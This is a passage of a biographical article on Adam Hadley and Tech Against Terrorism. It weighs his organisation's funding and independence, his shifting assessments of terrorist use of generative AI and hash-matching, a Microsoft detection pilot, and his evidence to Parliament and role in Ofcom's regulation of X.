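Hadley said in 2025 that he had a staff of five to ten people. "I don't want a bigger team. I don't want more funding," he told the Combating Terrorism Center. He believes that organisations become less effective as they grow, and that a tight budget forces his team to think about results. He also says software makes the team as productive as 50 or 100 people, though he offered no measurement.

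His organisation took a different line four months later, in its account of the 10,000 links. It called its resources limited, asked what it could achieve with "meaningful government investment", and urged governments to pay for more analysts. The appeal reads like a case for funding his own team as well as others, though Hadley could reasonably want other bodies to grow while his stays small. Round-the-clock work is also a difficulty for the argument for staying small. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes more than four full-time employees, so a team this size must rely heavily on people being on call.

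The figure of five to ten also leaves out the nearly free help from QuantSpark's engineers. Hadley said building the software at commercial rates would not have been viable.

This complicates the organisation's claim that equal funding from governments and industry keeps it neutral. In its 2020–21 annual report, Tech Against Terrorism said that the industry's share came through GIFCT, and named Canada, the United Kingdom, Spain, Switzerland and South Korea as its government funders. The funding statement gives no amounts, so outsiders can't use it to check the split. It also doesn't estimate the value of QuantSpark's help.

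An equal split makes it harder for either side to dictate terms, but the organisation still needs money from the companies it sends alerts to and from governments whose terrorist lists it applies. QuantSpark's support reduces that dependence but makes the organisation more dependent on Hadley, who runs the consultancy. He and QuantSpark are the only two members of the non-profit's board. QuantSpark also names the British and Australian governments as clients. The organisation would be vulnerable if Hadley left or his company could no longer afford to help, but none of this shows that a funder has influenced an alert.

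Hadley replies that independence lets his organisation challenge both technology companies and governments. In 2025 he publicly accused major technology companies of "a profound moral failure" over terrorist content and said that governments had forgotten counter-terrorism. He also criticised funders, saying they often want talking points and pay for conflicting projects.

Hadley became a Commander of the Order of the British Empire (CBE), a rank below the order's knights and dames, in the King's Birthday Honours list of 14 June 2024. Jonathan Hall, Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism laws, praised his "principled and expert agitation". Hadley credited his team and said the award also reflected the need not to overlook counter-terrorism while governments concentrated on threats from hostile states.

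## Generative AI and his present work, 2023–2026

In November 2023, a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Hadley's organisation published its first findings on how terrorists were using generative AI. *Early Terrorist Adoption of Generative AI* counts more than 5,000 AI-generated items that analysts had archived from terrorist and violent extremist spaces online, and gives four examples. A technical support group for Islamic State supporters had published a guide to using ChatGPT securely. One supporter claimed to have transcribed and translated a leader's message with an open-source tool. An outlet sympathetic to al-Qaeda had very probably based its posters on AI-generated images. A channel on a messaging app was sharing racist and pro-Nazi pictures, allegedly made with an ordinary app from Google's store.

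None of these appears to be official propaganda from a listed group, which is the material TCAP covers. The count also has no time period or total for comparison, so it shows that people were experimenting but not how common this was. The organisation called the experiments tentative but expected more to follow.

It also drew up a list of possible misuses. Tech Against Terrorism's *Terrorist Use of Generative AI* gives six:

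- making thousands of altered versions of one image or video;
- reworking old propaganda so that it looks new;
- producing entirely artificial speeches, images or interactive environments;
- designing variants specifically to get past moderation;
- translating text automatically into many languages;
- tailoring messages to particular groups of potential recruits.

Hadley was most concerned about altered images, and warned that month that terrorists who produced them at scale could "destroy hash-sharing".

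Hash matching, as Tech Against Terrorism Europe explains, compares uploads with items already identified as terrorist. A new AI-generated picture therefore has nothing to match, however obvious its message would be to a person. The method works well when ten thousand people share one video, but badly when software makes ten thousand different versions and people share each a few times, because analysts then have to find nearly every version themselves.

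Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes, but a generative model can redraw the background and move the figures while keeping the message, until the new fingerprint no longer resembles the old one. A platform can accept looser matches, but it will then block more innocent pictures. Still, "destroy" was too strong a word, since hashes would continue to catch copies of the propaganda already in circulation. In an outside assessment, *The Next Paradigm-Shattering Threat*, Wells (2024) also found that experimentation had been relatively limited and singled out the evasion of hashing as a more worrying possibility.

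### The Microsoft project

On the eve of a Christchurch Call summit in Paris on 10 November 2023, Microsoft and Hadley's organisation announced that they would try to build a detector for new material. Tech Against Terrorism agreed to give Microsoft access to TCAP, whose archive the partners would use to test and improve Azure AI Content Safety, a Microsoft service that uses AI models to flag harmful text, images and video. Such a model analyses an item's content instead of looking up its fingerprint, so it can flag a picture that nobody has seen before. It might also distinguish a post that promotes extremism from one that opposes it, which is difficult for simpler systems. A person would review whatever the software flagged.

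The partners planned to measure how often the tool missed terrorist content, how often it flagged innocent content, and whether it was biased. If it worked, small platforms could get it through TCAP. Hadley was cautious about the outcome. He told WIRED that the aim was to "figure out if there are ways" to use the archive for detection, in a remark reproduced in Tech Against Terrorism's *News Mention* (2023).

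The partners hoped to brief the public on their first findings after six months, around May 2024. Neither appears to have published any results, and Tech Against Terrorism's website doesn't list a detector described as Microsoft's among its products. The pilot may have failed, or Microsoft may have used what it learned to improve its own service. Outsiders can't tell whether the tool helps small platforms, although the prospect of helping them was much of the public case for giving a large company access to an archive built with Canadian government money.

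In 2025, Hadley described a more modest use of AI. His team was building tools with large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to check whether platforms had removed the content the team had reported.

### From warning to "0.01 percent"

After the 2023 report, Hadley's organisation asked Ofcom to add generative AI to its register of risks as the regulator prepared to enforce Britain's new Online Safety Act. In its consultation response, Tech Against Terrorism said it had found "little evidence" that terrorists were exploiting the technology systematically, and described the threat as medium to long term.

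Hadley and his organisation were more dramatic in the press. When the social network Gab hosted racist chatbots, Hadley told WIRED that the chatbots' weaponisation was "not just a possibility but a reality". He called for stronger moderation of generative AI, backed by "comprehensive legislation", according to Tech Against Terrorism's *News Mention*. In June 2024, *News Mention* quoted another WIRED article, in which the organisation warned that extremists could produce and spread violent content on a large scale.

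By July 2025 Hadley was playing down terrorists' use of generative AI. He told the Combating Terrorism Center that terrorists used the internet much as they had for years, to share content, talk, look for bomb-making material and do basic reconnaissance. AI had improved some of their output but had not caused a big shift. He was most concerned about content personalised to radicalise an individual or move them to act, but he put this at "0.01 percent of activity". He gave no data for the figure, so he probably meant "very little". The figure covers only personalised content, not all terrorist use of AI.

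Hadley's two positions are mostly consistent, since in 2023 he was warning about what would happen if terrorists altered images at scale, and in 2025 he was describing what they had done so far. His emphasis did change. In 2025 he complained that the debate about generative AI was pushing out common sense, although his organisation had helped to start it. He didn't return to his fear about hash sharing, the most testable part of the earlier warning. His organisation still distributes hash lists, so it evidently still finds them useful.

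He combined the two positions in his evidence to the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2025). He said AI had made terrorists more productive at creating content, but that this was "not significant" on its own. He argued that it mattered because platforms were doing so little that a large volume of material could overwhelm them. This is more convincing than either of his earlier statements because it explains how AI could do little harm on a well-moderated platform and a great deal on a neglected one.

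Jonathan Hall, the reviewer of terrorism laws who had praised Hadley in 2024, was also sceptical in 2025. Computer Weekly's *Terrorist potential of generative AI ‘purely theoretical’* reports Hall's view that AI could speed up propaganda but a flood was not inevitable. Groups such as al-Qaeda value authentic messages from their leaders, and material that looks machine-made could undermine them. Hall thought people on far-right forums would have fewer scruples. His argument is a reasonable objection to Hadley's fear of volume, at least for official propaganda, but supporters can run automated accounts without a leader's permission, and Hadley's analysts had already found a pro-al-Qaeda outlet apparently using generated images.

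Hall paid more attention than Hadley to chatbots, which he feared could draw lonely people into a closed loop of radicalisation. He expected any help AI gave with planning attacks to be incremental, and saw no basis for extending terrorism law to "purely theoretical use cases". That phrase describes the use of AI in attacks better than its use in propaganda, which people were already making with it. Hadley had asked for comprehensive legislation, but Hall suggested a narrow offence of making a computer program specifically designed to stir up hatred.

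Later evidence broadly supports the view that terrorists were slow to adopt generative AI. *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025) found that several groups had experimented with it, mainly to improve things they already did, and described adoption as relatively slow. By April 2026, the evidence was more worrying. The Home Affairs Committee's *Combatting new forms of extremism* (2026) cites evidence submitted by Tech Against Terrorism and others that extremists were using AI to write manifestos, raise funds, plan operations and write code for video games, but it doesn't indicate how often.

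### Automated accounts and neglected websites

In 2025, Hadley made an exception to his calm view of AI. He expected agentic AI to let one person run a network of perhaps 10,000 social media profiles that post by themselves. Agents reduce the technical skill this used to require. He thought such networks were "not so far away" and hoped the large platforms were using AI to stay ahead.

Some of the tools needed for Hadley's forecast to come true are now on sale. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, described a hacking-forum advertisement from 7 March 2026 for an AI system that phones people, talks to them and ranks them by how easily they could be deceived. The network warned that extremists could use such tools for recruitment or harassment. The advertisement makes Hadley's forecast more plausible, though it was aimed at fraudsters and doesn't show that any terrorist has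 bought such a system.

Hadley thought terrorist websites, a much older problem, were more urgent than generative AI. His organisation was tracking about 400 sites that it assessed were almost certainly owned or operated by designated terrorist organisations. They held terabytes of freely accessible material, and he said very little was being done about them.

Terrorist-operated websites are harder to deal with than posts on social media. A platform's moderators can delete a video from an account, but terrorists or their helpers run these sites, so someone has to persuade the company that hosts the site or registers its name to act. The owners can then move elsewhere. In its response to Ofcom, Hadley's organisation therefore also proposed targeting links to the sites. It suggested that platforms block a site's whole domain instead of individual pages, and pointed out that mainstream search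 engines often list such sites. The organisation keeps a database of the sites for platforms to use.

Hadley cited the Houthis, who control much of Yemen, as an example of this neglect. The United States lists them as terrorists, yet he said they published sophisticated propaganda on social media and their own websites without opposition. He thought they wanted recognition as much as military success, so a government that bombed them but ignored their media could help their cause.

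His argument for dealing with websites first is persuasive because the material is official and stays in one place. However, the figure of 400 doesn't show how many people visit the sites, and a few popular ones could matter more than hundreds that almost nobody reads.

### The case for AI in counterterrorism

Hadley is much more enthusiastic about AI as a tool for counterterrorism. He told the Combating Terrorism Center that it could help in three ways, starting with the work of individual analysts. He considers generative AI most useful for converting information from one form to another, such as translating a speech or extracting names from screenshots, rather than for producing text. He said it already made a good analyst ten times as productive. It can also draft an Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, in which an analyst lists rival explanations and checks the evidence against each. This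 used to take days, so analysts short of time skipped it.

The next gain would come from connecting systems. Police and intelligence agencies copy information between forms, notes and databases that don't work together. Hadley thinks AI could do much of this copying, particularly when officers have to decide which reports of possible radicalisation need attention first.

His most ambitious idea was to have AI agents sort through material in bulk for threats to life. In 2025, when agents were much less capable than they are now, he thought a system that replaced 400 analysts was probably a few years away. He argued that each agent would only need to be about 80 percent as good as an intern, because an agency could run tens of thousands of them.

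That argument is weaker than it sounds, because searching for rare threats produces many false alarms. Suppose that 100 of a million accounts belong to people planning violence. A system that spots 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else would find 80 and flag 9,999 innocent people. Running more agents would let the police check more accounts, but it wouldn't improve the ratio of correct to false alarms, especially if every agent used the same model and made the same mistakes. Hadley says his own organisation keeps people involved in its use of AI, and any agency that tried his larger scheme would need to do the same.

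He blames slow adoption in government on poor funding, lack of imagination and excessive legal caution. To those worried about leaks, he points out that agencies can run open-source models on computers cut off from the internet. That addresses leaks, but not whether officials should collect the data. He also heads a consultancy that sells AI systems and has government clients, so he has a commercial interest in faster adoption. He was less enthusiastic that October, when he told MPs that AI had not done much for British productivity.

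### Evidence to Parliament

Hadley appeared before the Home Affairs Committee on 28 October 2025 alongside Milo Comerford of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, and Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate. The inquiry was mainly about young people drawn into violence online, often without a clear ideology. Hadley agreed that this was a significant threat but said the main ones were still violent Islamists and the extreme far right.

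He was harshest about the platforms. He said they had dismissed many of their safety staff and turned off tools, and that some were actively promoting violent extremist content. He also said that anyone who knew the right keyword could find an Islamic State network on Instagram in 30 seconds. He had some recent evidence for this, as his analysts were then halfway through the month in which they reported 10,000 links.

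He also told MPs that hostile states were posing as extremists. His organisation had found what it believed were fake far-right groups, apparently trying to pay people to put graffiti on mosques in London. He admitted that nobody really knew where many divisive narratives came from, because platforms restricted access to data and governments weren't looking.

His main proposal was a single body to search the internet for terrorist content, child sexual abuse material and scams. He said this work then fell to members of the public, NGOs and police officers without the tools or training. Using the same technology for all three would probably save money, but it would also let one public body see a very wide range of what people post.

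He also suggested making some material illegal in itself, such as a terrorist's manifesto or anything a terrorist organisation produces. He said that under existing law, illegality usually depends on intent. A clearer rule would be easier for companies to follow, but journalists and researchers handle the same material, and Hadley's own archive holds it. He didn't say what exceptions he would make.

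Ahmed defended the Online Safety Act, which regulates a company's systems rather than individual posts, and blamed Ofcom for not using it. By his count, Ofcom had opened 21 investigations in two years, none into a major platform. Hadley replied that a regulator can't judge how well a system removes content without checking how much content is there. He was right, because a company could report a million removals and still have missed most of the problem.

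The committee's report repeated his description of Ofcom's role as "passive by design" and drew on his account of how social media companies profit from emotional reactions. It also quoted his remark that the internet had played a fundamental role in almost every recent British terrorism case, but that researchers knew very little about what the people involved had read or watched. The report recommended a long-term Home Office research programme. As the MP Margaret Mullane pointed out to Hadley, such a programme would need to study people who saw the same material and did nothing, because otherwise nobody could tell which signs predict violence.

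His search body does not appear in the report's summary. The committee's main recommendation was a new system for assessing people before anyone refers them to Prevent, the government's programme to stop people becoming terrorists. According to The National (2026), MPs also criticised gaps in the Online Safety Act and were concerned that small, high-risk platforms escaped proper regulation.

Hadley's position on regulation had changed a lot since 2018, when his team doubted that traditional law could keep up and promoted self-regulation alongside it. This was partly because he was talking about different companies. The start-ups he wanted to help in 2018 didn't know what to do, but in 2025 he was criticising rich companies that he thought knew exactly what to do and had stopped doing it. Still, asking Parliament to ban categories of content and place legal obligations on platforms goes well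 beyond the voluntary pledge he began with.

### Present position

Hadley is still executive director of Tech Against Terrorism and chief executive of QuantSpark. In June 2025 he and Natalia Gherman, the head of CTED, signed a memorandum of understanding for Tech Against Terrorism and CTED to work together against terrorists' use of the internet and other new technologies. Tech Against Terrorism also joined CTED's Global Research Network. No funding or deadlines were announced, so the agreement's practical value is hard to judge, but it does formalise CTED's relationship with a project it once described as its own.

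In Britain, his organisation has contributed to the regulation of X, formerly Twitter. On 15 May 2026 Ofcom (2026) accepted X's commitment to review reports of suspected illegal terrorist and hate content from British users within 24 hours on average. X also promised to review at least 85 percent of them within 48 hours, according to Reuters' *X agrees to British crackdown on hate speech and militant content* (2026). The promise covers only content that users report through a dedicated tool, so it doesn't require X to search for terrorist content itself, which Hadley had told MPs platforms should do.

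Ofcom named Tech Against Terrorism as one of eight organisations whose evidence it had reviewed. A member of the public asked to see that evidence. Ofcom's reply of 22 July, *Freedom of Information request* (2026), released some of the material and withheld the rest. Ofcom argued that disclosure could help offenders avoid detection and make it harder for its staff to discuss evidence frankly. It is therefore unclear how much Hadley's organisation influenced the agreement.
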